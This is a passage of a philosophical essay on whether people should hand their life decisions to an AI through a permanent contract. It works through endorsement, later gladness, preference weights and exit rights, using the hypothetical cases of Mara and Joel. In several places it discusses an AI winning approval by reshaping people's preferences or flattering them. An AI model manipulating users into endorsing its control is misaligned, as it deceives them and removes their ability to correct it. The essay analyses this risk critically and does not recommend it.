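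People may also fail to notice how much they have lost. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants who had played a board game with AI help showed no reliable advantage when they played alone, yet rated their success higher than people who had never had help. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed. After working with a confident AI, they stayed confident without it, whereas the doctors had lost confidence. So after ten years Joel might feel unable to run his life when he could, or feel sure that he could take over immediately when he couldn't. He couldn't learn much from either feeling about whether he had been right to sign.

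### Endorsement as a standard for AI

AI developers need a way to tell healthy reliance from unhealthy reliance, and several have turned to endorsement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants Claude to have. Its test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can then just write it. But if the person has said they want to improve, the same help could be a disservice.

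This is close to Frankfurt's idea of endorsement, and it allows for the difference between Mara and Joel, who could ask for the same help but endorse different amounts of it. But "on reflection" doesn't specify when the person reflects. Joel might give one answer today and the opposite answer after ten years of guidance, and an AI that had helped cause the change would have to decide which answer to believe.

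Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make the timing explicit. They argue that people's preferences develop partly through their dealings with AI, so an AI can't simply aim at satisfying preferences as though they were fixed. One of their requirements is *reflective endorsement*. Let *τ* (tau) stand for the whole course of events, including how the person changes, and let *θ*<sub>T</sub> (theta) stand for the person's preferences at the final time *T*. The requirement is

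$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon$$

Here *D* measures how dissatisfied the person is with what happened, judged by those final preferences, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. Judging by final preferences is attractive because people often resent a dentist or a strict teacher at the time and are grateful later.

It also gives an AI two ways to pass. It can produce a life that Joel would welcome, or it can produce a Joel who welcomes the life. Kanwal and Tran recognize the danger of manipulation, and they add a separate limit on influence. At each time *t*, the limit compares the preferences expected under the AI's policy *π* with those expected under a baseline policy *π*<sub>0</sub>:

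$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The function *d* measures the distance between the two. Designers cap this distance both at each step and in total over time. Suppose Joel now rates living near his sister at 8 out of 10. Left alone, he would rate it 7 in ten years. Under the AI, he would rate it 2 and be quite happy in Leeds. He endorses everything that happened, so *D* is zero, but the five-point gap could still exceed a cap.

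Choosing the baseline is the hard part. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, but they leave the choice open. Joel's baseline might be a life without AI, or one in which he took his sister's advice more often, and the same ten years could stay within a limit on influence by one baseline and exceed it by the other. A limit would also slow changes for the better as much as changes for the worse, and Joel signed because he thinks some of his priorities are wrong. Kanwal and Tran concede a similar point about addiction, where leaving a person's preferences alone may not help them.

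Another of their requirements applies more directly to the contract. When an AI is uncertain what someone really wants, it should give more weight to keeping that person's future options open, and a lifelong arrangement with no exit closes options off.

### Being glad afterwards

People facing a large decision often imagine looking back on it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a case in which this works well. She has to choose between working on a paper and going to a movie one evening. She realizes that if she works she will be glad tomorrow, and concludes that she should work. The prediction is good evidence because the reason she would be glad is that working was the better choice.

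A mother's gladness that she had the son she loves is a poorer guide. A fourteen-year-old can predict that if she has a baby now, she will reasonably be glad she did, but Harman still thinks she should wait. Her later preference would be reasonable because of a love she doesn't yet feel, so it gives her no reason to have the baby now. And if she waits, she will probably have a different child at twenty-six and be glad of that, so by the same reasoning she should both have a baby now and wait.

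She also cannot settle the choice by asking which option would make her *more* glad. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely coping. A fifth child would leave the whole family worse off, but the mother would be passionately glad if she had the child and only mildly glad if she stopped at four.

Harman's closest case to Joel's is someone who likes their habit of challenging authority and is thinking of joining the Army Reserves. They know the army would make them more respectful of authority and teach them to value the change. Harman denies that this is a good reason to enlist. The things she lists as spoiling such reasoning include unreasonable attitudes, misleading evidence, attachment to someone, and being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Most of these could affect Joel's reasoning. If the AI sent him to Leeds, he might marry there, and after ten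 years the man who would have stayed near his sister might seem like a stranger.

Howard is even more suspicious, and thinks that being glad of a choice never justifies it by itself. She discusses John Rawls's example of a psychiatrist who considers giving a patient a treatment that would replace one of her philosophical beliefs and leave her glad she had been treated. The psychiatrist could defend the treatment by saying that she would be glad, but he could explain her gladness only by saying that he had treated her. He would have explained what caused her approval without giving any reason for the treatment.

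Howard also retells a story about an old French circus clown whose father broke his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. Howard thinks the father should have distrusted this gratitude in advance, since breaking the boy's legs would leave him with few other lives to prefer. The father should have considered both the future he planned and the one in which his son kept healthy legs. With healthy legs, the son would also have been glad, and nobody would have had reason to suspect that he was making the best of an injury.

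The method doesn't always give an answer. Howard and Harman both discuss parents deciding whether a deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that gives some access to sound. The child could grow up to be glad of either decision, and reasonably so. Harman thinks the parents should choose the implant because deafness closes off more than it offers. Howard doesn't accept that comparison and thinks the parents must look for reasons other than the child's later gladness.

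Howard is mainly concerned with people who decide for others, but she applies the method to one's own choices too. If Joel signs, he will probably be glad, but he will have good reason to suspect that his gladness is sour grapes, because the contract rules out nearly every other way of living. If he refuses, he may be glad or sorry, and either reaction would be easier to trust. This counts against signing on the basis of predicted contentment. It doesn't show that signing would be bad for him, since the AI might find him work he would never have found on his own, and he could be right to love it.

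### The reply that every upbringing does this

Joel has a good answer to this suspicion. Mara's parents taught her to value independence, and she now approves of how they raised her. If approval counts for nothing whenever the thing approved of helped to cause it, then neither her approval nor anyone's gratitude for piano lessons counts. Howard makes the same point against Rawls. All values have causes, and a patient who came to hold new values over time might be able to defend them without appealing to the treatment.

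One difference is whether such reasons exist. A pianist who is glad she took lessons can point to the music, which even people who never took a lesson can hear. Joel could point to a back that no longer hurts, or to savings he didn't have before. If he could say only that he had learned to trust the AI, he would be repeating the psychiatrist's answer.

The cases also differ in how easily approval could have failed to appear. Approval is evidence that an arrangement was good only to the extent that people are likelier to approve of good arrangements than of bad ones. In the form of Bayes' rule,

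$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{approval})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{approval})} = \frac{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

In an example with invented figures, the odds that the arrangement was good start out even. If 80 percent of people with a good upbringing later approve of it, and 40 percent of people with a bad one do, a person's approval raises the odds to two to one. But if an AI is so skilled at making people content that 95 percent approve when it has served them well and 90 percent when it hasn't, approval barely changes the odds. Approval might even lower them, since users in *Who's in Charge?* who had adopted false beliefs gave more favorable ratings than average.

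The two percentages usually differ for upbringing because teachers, friends and other people's parents also influence children, and because upbringing ends. At eighteen, many children leave home and reject much of what they learned. Approval that survives all this has been tested. A cult that keeps its children at home removes that test, and most people rightly trust those children's approval less, though it may be just as sincere. Joel's contract would be more like the cult, unless he kept friends who disagreed with the AI and spent long stretches deciding things without it.

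Mara's later satisfaction should also count for less as evidence, because some of it might be habit. But she could watch how her neighbors fared under the AI, and if the offer was still open she could change her mind. Her continued refusal would then be somewhat better evidence than Joel's continued contentment, because she would have had a way to act on her doubts.

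## Whether either preference can settle a choice with unknown outcomes

Suppose Mara has thought about her father and the bicycle and still wants to run her own life, and Joel, after the same scrutiny, still wants better judgment than his own to guide him. Neither knows how life under the AI would turn out. Whether either wish can still settle the choice depends on its role in their reasoning. A wish could break a tie, add weight to one side, exclude other reasons from consideration, or set a limit that no outcome can override.

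### Four roles for a preference

A tie-breaker applies only when the options are otherwise equal. Mara might say that if her life would go equally well either way, she would rather decide for herself. That preference settles the choice only if she knows the results would be equal or nearly so, and being unable to tell which is better doesn't show that they are. Someone bidding on two locked suitcases can't tell which is worth more, but has no reason to think their contents are worth the same. If the AI's makers added £500 a year to the offer and Mara still couldn't choose, the two lives were not tied for her, because even a small bonus would break a tie.

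When the wish is weighed along with the results, it settles the choice only if it outweighs any results that could favor the other option. Mara therefore needs some idea of how good life under the AI could be, and Joel needs some idea of how bad it could be.

A preference that excludes certain considerations works like Raz's exclusionary reasons. Mara might refuse to consider whether she would be happier under the AI, just as someone who has promised to keep a secret doesn't consider how much they would enjoy telling it. This settles the choice if she has a good reason for the exclusion and nothing she still considers favors the AI. If she excludes comfort and income but not her father's safety, the AI could still be the better choice because it would keep him safer.

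The usual reasons for leaving possible experiences out of a decision don't cover Mara's case. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, propose a model in which a commitment keeps a preference in place unless an experience is intense enough to dislodge it. A student who gets a paper cut while reading philosophy shouldn't reconsider her degree, because nobody who reconsidered so easily would ever finish one. But life under the AI might be enormously better or worse than Mara's present life, and the model doesn't exclude experiences that intense.

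A limit rules an option out whatever its results. A man who would never sell his vote can refuse without knowing the highest bid. If Mara's wish is a limit, it settles the choice without any estimate of how life under the AI would go, as long as signing would certainly cross that limit and refusing wouldn't cross another.

Joel's wish to defer to the AI becomes strange when taken to its limit. He would have to say that he will follow the AI however badly things turn out, but he wants to follow it because he thinks its judgment is better than his. If following it led to one disaster after another, he would have to wonder whether its judgment was better after all.

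### How heavy the preference must be

The weight reading is the easiest to work through with numbers. The figures here are invented for illustration and come from no study. Let *x* be how much better the results would be for a person under the AI than without it, leaving out any value they put on who decides. Mara and Joel know only that *x* lies somewhere between −20 and +25. Let *m* be what governing herself is worth to Mara, and *j* what deferring to better judgment is worth to Joel in itself. The advantage of accepting over refusing is then

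$$\text{Mara: } x - m \qquad\qquad \text{Joel: } x + j$$

| Whose preference, and its value | Advantage of accepting | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mara, *m* = 30 | between −50 and −5 | Refuse at every value of *x* |
| Mara, *m* = 10 | between −30 and +15 | Not settled |
| Joel, *j* = 25 | between +5 and +50 | Accept at every value of *x* |
| Joel, *j* = 15 | between −5 and +40 | Not settled |

When *m* is 30, Mara can refuse without knowing *x*, since even the best result would leave her 5 short. When *m* is 10, she needs to know more. Nothing she knows makes the middle of the range more likely than either end, so the midpoint, 2.5, doesn't give her a reason to refuse.

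If Joel wants the AI's guidance because it would improve his health and savings, *x* already includes those improvements, and including them in his 25 would count them twice. Only what he would still want if the results were equal belongs in *j*, and the money experiments gave little evidence that anyone wants guidance apart from its results.

Joel also gets the 25 only if the AI judges better than he does, whereas Mara's 30 doesn't depend on how good the AI is. Bad judgment is one of the more likely causes of a bad result, although a low *x* wouldn't prove that the AI had judged badly, since a good judge can be unlucky. So Joel is most likely to miss out on the 25 when he needs it to make up for his losses.

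In *Transformative Decisions*, Reuter and Messerli (2018) reason in a similar way about having a child. Their example is a woman who bases 40 percent of her decision on what her partner wants, 35 percent on money and 25 percent on what being a parent would be like, which she can't know. Her partner strongly wants a child, and money counts equally for both options. Without the unknown part, having a child scores 0.575 and remaining childless scores 0.175. Even if parenthood would feel so bad that the full 25 percent went to remaining childless, that option would score only 0.425, so she can rationally choose to have a child.

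In general, for two options *A* and *B* whose scores *U* leave out the unknown part, the known reasons settle the choice when

$$|U_A - U_B| \geq w$$

where *w* is the weight of the unknown part. If *w* is half or more, the unknown can overturn any lead. Reuter and Messerli also work out how quickly the position improves as *w* falls. They imagine five other considerations of equal weight, each wholly for or wholly against an option, which gives 32 possible combinations. Just below one half, the known reasons settle the choice in only two of them. Below 37.5 percent they settle it in 12, and at 16 percent they settle it in all 32.

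Reuter and Messerli then asked hundreds of people online how they would weigh the considerations in three decisions: whether to become a parent, whether to become a vampire, and whether to leave an Earth that aliens had taken over. Respondents often gave only minor weight to what the new life would be like. According to Strohmaier and Messerli, people who already had children weighed the considerations much as people without children did, so becoming a parent may not change people much.

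But people may give little weight to an unknown because it is hard to think about. *Evaluating Transformative Decisions* attributes the findings to an *evaluability bias*, the tendency to weigh considerations by how easy they are to evaluate rather than by how important they are. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* makes a similar criticism. Mara should take this seriously, because her 30 may partly reflect how easily she can picture losing the self-government she has had for years, while the benefits of the AI are vague.

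The model is also built to limit how much the unknown can count. Each consideration gets a score between 0 and 1, so what parenthood is like can never count for more than its share. The range from −20 to +25 sets a similar limit for Mara and Joel. On Paul's view, the unknown part of a new life might be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else, in which case no such range could be trusted.

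### Where the weights come from

The deepest objection applies to both wishes. If Mara says that governing herself is worth 30 on the same scale as *x*, she is claiming that it matters more than the best life the AI could give her. To know that, she would have to know roughly how good that life could be, but she began her argument by saying that she couldn't compare the two lives. If she can compare them after all, she doesn't have the problem that her preference was supposed to solve, and if she can't, she has no basis for the 30. A human who insists that no pleasure of vampire life could make up for losing the sunrise is in the same position, having no idea what those pleasures are.

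The objection also applies to Joel, who needs to know that guidance is worth more than the worst the AI could do to him. Excluding the results from consideration doesn't avoid the objection either. Mara would be foolish to ignore the results if they might be a hundred times more important than anything she has ever cared about, so to exclude them she has to assume that they aren't.

One reply is that Mara is only partly ignorant of *x*, and she only needs to know that it can't be more than about 25. Villiger argues in *A rational route to transformative decisions* (2021) that some general facts apply to experiences of every kind, so a person always knows at least roughly what range of values an outcome could have. Mara might reason that she would still have one body and twenty-four hours a day, and that people get used to most comforts. Although becoming a vampire might remove some of these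 limits, having a well-chosen pension probably wouldn't.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew uses other people's reports to narrow the range further. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, 40 percent of parents put the value of having children at 2 and 60 percent put it at 4. A would-be parent who resembles them can expect a value of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4, or 3.2, without knowing what parenthood is like. Yoaav Isaacs objects that standard utilities have no common scale across people, so one parent's 4 may not mean what another's does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Moss adds that people who rely on such reports must also be able to rule out being exceptions. If half of all women called childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who declined an epidural did, a woman who hadn't decided about the epidural wouldn't know that her own chance of finding it miraculous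 was one half. Mara also has no reports to use, because nobody has lived under such a contract.

Villiger's *Rational transformative decision-making* (2023) accepts that the unknown can swamp the known, but argues that people who desire a transformative outcome can control this danger by using what they learned from previous decisions. Joel's previous decisions, however, include the four apartments he was enthusiastic about and then regretted.

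The reply from partial ignorance seems right, but it means that Mara's preference can settle the choice only while the evidence shows that *x* is below 30, the weight she gives that preference. Even if she can say today that *x* is at most 25, a good study could show tomorrow that it may be 40, and her preference would no longer settle the choice.

Another reply is that Mara doesn't need a weight because her ranking of the two lives may have a gap. Standard decision theory assumes that rankings are *complete*, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that hardly anyone has such a ranking of all the films on a streaming service, and nobody blames people for lacking one. Reuter and Messerli suggest that the choice to become a vampire might be similar, so someone could prefer neither life and still not be indifferent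 between them. If Mara's ranking has a gap here, neither option is worse by her standards, and she can reasonably choose the one that lets her run her own life.

This permits her to refuse, but also to accept. Gaps can also lose her money if she doesn't act on the same preference each time. Suppose the AI's makers offer her £500 to sign. She can't rank the offer against her present life, and she refuses. A year later they make the offer again without the £500. She can't rank that either, but this time she signs. She now has what she turned down, minus £500. A steady wish either to govern herself or to defer would have protected her equally well from this loss.

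A gap in Mara's values is also different from a gap in her knowledge. Suppose someone could show her thirty years under the AI. If she still couldn't rank the two lives, her values don't determine an answer. If she would then know at once which she wanted, she lacks information, and her preference is a substitute for an answer that exists but that she can't reach.

Mara might reply instead that self-government is a limit on her choices, so she doesn't need to weigh it against anything. But she would then have to refuse whatever the stakes, even at a one-in-three risk of a fatal mistake, and few people would want to be bound by that. If she makes an exception for stakes that high, she needs to know how high they are in her own case, and she is again weighing them against self-government. She also has to decide how the limit applies to risks to self-government itself. Refusing might lead to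 an illness that leaves her unable to run anything, so she can't forbid herself every action that might end her self-government. She has to distinguish a certain loss from a possible one, and explain why a certain loss is always worse than a very probable one.

Mara does best by combining these replies. She can refuse to give up self-government except to avoid a catastrophe, and then judge whether the contract is likely to prevent one. This is a much cruder comparison than adding up the value of two whole lives, and she may well be able to make it. But the objection still succeeds against anyone who thinks a preference can settle the choice without any view of the outcomes.

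### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own answer is that people can make such choices by asking whether they want to find out what the outcome is like. Someone deciding whether to try durian can't know if she will like it, but she can know whether she wants to find out. Paul calls the value of finding out *revelatory value*, and it doesn't depend on whether the fruit is delicious or disgusting. For choices that also change the person, the question becomes whether she wants to discover her new preferences. To choose rationally to have a child, she must want to find out whether and how her preferences will change, and to refuse rationally, she must prefer not to. A parent who later regrets her choice didn't necessarily choose irrationally, because she did make the discovery she chose.

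If Mara took this advice, she would ignore how pleasant or dreary life under the AI might be and ask whether she was curious about it. But many other things would also satisfy her curiosity. Ulusoy (2018), in *Transformative Experiences and How to Live Life to the Fullest*, argues that a taste for discovery gives no reason to choose one transformation over another. A newcomer would learn a new taste from either durian or Vegemite, so wanting to learn new tastes gives her no reason to pick one over the other. Even a person who is tired of her present preferences and longs for new ones has no reason yet to become a parent rather than move abroad. Villiger lists the same problem among the main criticisms of Paul's proposal. Joel would face it if a second company offered him a different AI.

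Paul could reply that curiosity is often specific. A man may long to know what it is like to be a father and have no interest in living in Portugal. That is true, and it answers part of Ulusoy's criticism. But the man is presumably more curious about fatherhood because of something he already knows, such as that it includes a child. Once that knowledge guides his choice, his reason is no longer just the value of discovery.

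Villiger also reports a more basic difficulty. If the unknown value of life under the AI could outweigh money and duty, it could outweigh the value of discovery too, and Paul hasn't explained why discovery should be an exception.

The proposal works best when little is at stake. In *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, Bykvist (2019) thinks it is sensible to eat durian in a safe place out of curiosity, but that someone who joined a war to find out how it felt would sound frivolous. He would have to weigh his curiosity against the danger to himself and consider whether the war was just. Bykvist concludes that wanting to know what something is like is one ordinary value among others. Reuter and Messerli's surveys had a similar result, with people relying mainly on discovery only when choosing whether to become a vampire.

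Wanting to discover what it is like to live under the AI is an especially poor reason for Mara to sign this contract. If she signs, she will find out, but the AI will then decide whether she ever discovers anything else on that scale. A curious person might prefer to keep that decision for herself.

The wishes to govern oneself and to defer do better in this respect, because they are about something definite. Mara's wish to govern herself distinguishes this contract from parenthood or a move to Portugal, since only the contract would stop her from making any more major decisions. It also gives her reason to prefer a contract that covers only her pension to one that covers everything, and one with an exit to one without. A taste for discovery might reverse these preferences, because the most extreme version would be the most novel.

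A person's wish to govern herself doesn't help her choose between two lives she would run herself. If she is deciding whether to become a nurse or a furniture maker, she needs other reasons.

Joel's wish is also definite, but it's harder for him to tell what would satisfy it. It favors deferring to the AI over following his brother-in-law's hunches, but it gives him no way to choose between two AIs with equally good records and different values.

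Paul might say that neither wish leads to an authentic choice, since neither Mara nor Joel can imagine the life they are choosing or refusing. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that Paul's own proposal, to choose for the sake of discovery, has the same fault, because people who choose this way haven't imagined the new life either.

### When the choice changes the preference

Mara may stop caring about self-government after ten years under the AI. Her first-order desires could change too, but it seemed she could solve that problem by asking which desires she wanted to have. Strohmaier and Messerli credit this solution to Ullmann-Margalit and discuss it using the example of Anne. Anne would rather travel than have a child, but expects that she would prefer being settled if she had one. On this approach, Anne should ask which of the two preferences she wants to have.

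They ask why the higher preference should have any special authority. Anne might want to be someone who loves family life, become a mother, and be miserable. Strohmaier and Messerli cite studies which found that parents' satisfaction with their lives falls on average and stays below its earlier level for several years. They also note that Anne's higher preference may change along with the lower one. Pettigrew thinks that appealing to higher preferences only moves the difficulty up a level, since Anne would then have to choose between her present and future higher preferences.

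Frankfurt's critics worried that each desire would need another one above it. Mara faces a different difficulty, which is that her preferences may change over time. Even if her wish to govern herself is her highest-order preference, she still has to decide whether it should prevail over the wish that might replace it.

Bykvist draws a distinction that may help. He loves fermented cabbage and wants to eat it in the future, but only if he still likes it then. He also wants to be honest in the future, even if he stops caring about honesty. The first preference depends on his still having it later, and the second expresses an ideal. If Mara's wish is like the taste for cabbage, the prospect of losing it shouldn't trouble her. If it is an ideal, she has no reason to give it less weight now just because the AI might cause her to lose it.

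Joel can ask himself the same question. If he wants guidance only as long as he keeps wanting it, he should insist on a contract he can leave. The permanent contract makes sense only if guidance is an ideal for him, so that he wants the AI to overrule him even after he has come to hate its guidance. Some people may want this, but it is a much stronger wish than the one Joel started with.

But having an ideal doesn't prove that it should settle the choice. The later Mara might have her own ideal of being free from all that deciding. Bykvist's distinction explains why the present Mara isn't confused when she ignores the prediction, but not why her ideal should count for more than the later Mara's.

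Pettigrew's alternative is to give each self a share of the say. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, the past Anne gets a weight of 0.1, the present Anne 0.6 and the future Anne 0.3. The past and future selves value settling down at 2 and traveling at 1, and the present self has the opposite values. The totals are

$$\text{Settling: } 0.1(2) + 0.6(1) + 0.3(2) = 1.4$$

$$\text{Traveling: } 0.1(1) + 0.6(2) + 0.3(1) = 1.6$$

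So Anne should travel. But suppose that half the future weight belongs to a possible Anne who would value settling down at 5, with everything else the same. The total for settling then rises to 1.85, and she should have the child.

Strohmaier and Messerli find this more promising than relying on higher preferences. Pettigrew gives less weight to selves who share less of the present self's values and memories, so a Mara whom the AI had thoroughly changed would count for little. But the example shows how much influence one very enthusiastic future self can have. An AI that could make Mara adore the contract might win her consent just by doing so, unless that future self's weight was discounted steeply enough. Someone would have to choose the discount, which brings back the problem of setting weights.

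### Who can still change course

If Joel signs and later wants his independence back, he can't act on that wish, because signing removed his means of revising the choice. If Mara refuses and later wants guidance, she can still look for it. Even if the offer has expired, she could defer to her sensible aunt, another AI or a religious order.

This seems to favor Mara, but Joel could object that it assumes her values. People who value self-government naturally think it matters that they can change their minds, but someone who wants to stop being in charge may see losing that ability as the whole appeal of deferring.

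Part of the case for keeping a way out applies even to someone who doesn't value self-government. Suppose that *x* is equally likely to be −20 or +25, and that Joel cares only about results. If he signs permanently, his average result is 2.5. If he could try the arrangement, learn the value of *x*, and leave if it was −20, he would get 25 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 12.5. The trial itself might make him worse off, but it would still be better on average than signing permanently if it lowered his result by less than 10.

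Joel can answer that he would use the exit badly. He might leave when the AI made him do his back exercises and stay when it flattered him. If he always left in the good case and stayed in the bad one, he could expect −10, which is worse than signing permanently. Whether the exit helps him therefore depends on his judgment, which he distrusts. The argument works for him only if he can recognize a disaster while living in one, but most people can probably do that, even if they make poor choices about things like which apartment to rent.

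A better argument starts from Joel's own wish. He wants the best available judgment to guide him, but the contract is permanent for everybody. If the AI concluded after twelve years that Joel would now do better by deciding for himself, it couldn't release him. If a wiser AI became available, he couldn't switch to it. Someone who wanted the best available judgment to govern his life would also want it to decide whether the arrangement should continue. So Joel has a reason, independent of Mara's values, to reject the permanent contract.

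A contract that let the AI release Joel, or pass him on to a better AI, would meet this objection, though he still couldn't leave on his own initiative. If Mara thinks this is bad in itself, she is assuming that it is valuable to revise one's choices oneself, and Joel needn't share that view. People who take monastic vows or promise to stay married "until death" often think the promise would be worth less if they had kept a way out. They may be mistaken, but another person's preference for keeping his options open doesn't show that they are.

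The asymmetry therefore favors refusing a permanent contract, even for someone like Joel, because the AI may be wrong or a better one may appear. It gives neither of them a reason to refuse an arrangement they could cancel next spring.

### When the handover binds other people

So far Mara and Joel have each decided only for themselves. Now suppose they live in a town of 10,000 people, and the town is considering a contract under which an AI would permanently decide everyone's work, housing and medical care. Six thousand residents want what Joel wants, and four thousand want what Mara wants.

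Adding up the weights requires a common scale for different people's preferences, and Isaacs objected that standard utilities don't provide one. Suppose the town had such a scale, and deferring was worth 25 to each of the six thousand and self-government 30 to each of the four thousand. The handover would gain 150,000 and lose 120,000, but that total wouldn't answer Mara's complaint. Joel's wish was a reason for him to defer because deferring would carry out *his* considered will. If the AI ran Mara's life, it would carry out Joel's will and frustrate hers, however sincerely he endorsed the arrangement.

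Likewise, if Mara's side had the majority and banned all such contracts, she couldn't defend the ban by saying how much she wants to run her own life. The ban would stop Joel from living as he wants and do nothing to protect her control over her own life. She might have other grounds, such as a fear that the company would exploit people like him, but she would have to defend those without appealing to her preference about her own life.

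*Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* quotes the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi's proposal that people have a moral right to decide autonomously to discover, by making a transformative choice, how their lives will go and who they will become. The proposed right comes with a duty not to interfere with other people's transformative choices. If there is such a right, it supports letting Joel sign for himself. But it doesn't entitle the six thousand people who each hold it to transform Mara's life.

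The town could let each resident choose for housing and medical care, but it has one water supply and one set of courts, and whoever runs them will run them for both Mara and Joel. Some people will live with an arrangement they didn't want, and the town needs reasons it can give them. *Choosing to be changed* argues that reasons grounded in a person's identity can often justify a transformative choice to those it affects. Julia's family might accept her being a doctor as a reason for going to Syria. Joel's relief at being guided may likewise explain to his sister why he signed, but it gives Mara no reason to let an AI judge her lawsuit. He would have to show her, for example, that the AI gives fairer verdicts or that the town made its decision by a fair vote.

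A fair vote can give people a reason to accept a decision they dislike, but that reason comes from the vote rather than from the majority's preference for guidance. Losing a vote is tolerable partly because the losers can try again, and a vote to hand everything over for good removes that chance. It also binds children born in the town the following year, who could not have been asked what they prefer and may turn out to be more like Mara than Joel.
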